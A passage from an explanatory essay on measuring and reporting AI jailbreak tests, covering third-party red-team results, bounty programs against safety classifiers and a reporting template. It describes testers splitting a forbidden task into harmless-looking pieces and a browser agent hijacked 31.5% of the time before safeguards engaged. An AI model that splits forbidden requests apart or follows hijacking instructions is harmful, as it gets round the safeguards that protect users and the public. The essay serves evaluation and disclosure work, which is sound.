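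The outcome also depended on what counted as a success. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in four tasks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work, and that in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. Four of those ten ended with a working exploit, which the testers completed with a weaker model's help. Anthropic didn't count these against Fable 5.1, partly because it expects weaker models to produce comparable results on their own. This argument is reasonable but needs a test in which the weaker model works without help. A reader who cares only about whether the attacker gets a working exploit would count four successes.

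Other testers found less. The company 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could weaponize. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics, and succeeded on two of the dual-use topics and none of the harmful ones. If the 100 harmful topics are treated as a sample of similar topics, the upper bound on the attacker's success rate for such topics is 3%.

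Anthropic also runs its own automated attacker, which can send up to 400 requests per run and return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal. Anthropic runs the test suite eight times on each model and counts these runs as eight attempts at each task.

**Bounties.** A bug bounty pays outsiders for successful attacks, so it brings in more people, with more ideas, than a company can hire. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model protected by experimental filters. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. Those filters blocked too many harmless requests, so Anthropic put a more practical version online in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal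 jailbreak.

The two results are compatible because the filters and the rules had changed. They show why a clean bounty result doesn't transfer to the next version of a product. A bounty is also hard to convert into a rate, because nobody knows how many participants made a serious effort, and someone with a working attack may choose not to report it. However, a bounty gives some idea of how much skill and money an attack requires, which one tester can't learn from any number of reruns.

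Whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak is a yes-or-no question about breadth, which a mean success rate doesn't measure, as the earlier example of models A and B showed.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they cover, how much work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. It found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The strength of such a finding depends on how thorough the search was, so a report of "none found" should always state how many hours the testers spent, how many testers there were, and what access they had to the system.

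### Reasons for publishing less

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. Publishing the attacks that worked would give them to attackers, and publishing test prompts would let other developers train their models to refuse exactly those prompts. Repeated tests cost money, especially when each attempt is a long agent task. Safeguards also change often, so a rate may be out of date within weeks.

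Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, which it describes as tighter security for more capable models. Outside testers therefore can't measure the model without the classifiers, but their tests are closer to what most users face.

Critics object that some developers publish much less than others. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. VentureBeat contrasted the same card with Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, which gave success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards.

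News coverage can give companies an incentive to test less and disclose less. The VentureBeat article's headline was that Anthropic's browser agent was hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. With safeguards, the figure was 0.5%. A company that publishes only a score on known attacks gives journalists no such number to quote, so it can look safer than a company that tested harder and disclosed more.

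The critics have the better case on reporting counts. Developers have good reason to keep prompts secret, but not to withhold how many prompts they used, how many attempts each received and how many attempts succeeded. Those numbers would help attackers very little, and a developer that has calculated a rate already has them. Because safeguards change, there is good reason to report the rate with a date and version. Cost is a reason to run a small test, and readers will be able to see from the interval how small it was.

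### A reporting template

The right-hand column describes an invented test.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of attempts or of requests, and the value of k | Share of attempts; share of requests with at least one success in 20 |
| Target | Model version, date, filters, and which model answered | Version 3.1 on May 4, all filters on; a fallback model answered 2% of attempts, with no successes |
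| Prompts | Number, source and method of selection | 200 requests, drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 |
| Attempts | Number per prompt, independence, stopping rule, errors | 20 new conversations each, fixed in advance; 35 timeouts repeated |
| Attack | Fixed or adaptive, and what it was tuned on | One fixed template, tuned on other requests |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt | Provider's defaults, no system prompt |
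| Judge errors | Hand checks of flagged and unflagged responses | People confirmed 96 of 120 flagged responses and found no successes in 400 random unflagged ones |
| Result and interval | Estimate, 95% interval and method | 2.4% of attempts (1.1% to 3.7%, from averages per request); 15% of requests (11% to 21%, Wilson) |
| Raw counts | Number of requests with each number of successes | 0 successes: 170 requests; 1: 15; 2: 6; 4: 4; 7: 3; 16: 2 |
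| Effort | People, hours and access | One tester, six hours, ordinary customer access |

The raw counts take up one line and don't reveal any prompts, but they let readers calculate rates that the tester didn't report. For the example, the unbiased estimator described earlier gives an ASR@10 of 10.5%. The counts also show that two requests account for a third of the successes, so the developer should probably look at those two first.

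Hand checks of 400 of the 3,880 unflagged responses found no successes, so at 95% confidence the judge may have missed successes in up to 0.75% of the unflagged responses. That would add about 29 to the 96 confirmed successes and raise the success rate from the observed 2.4% to 3.1%.
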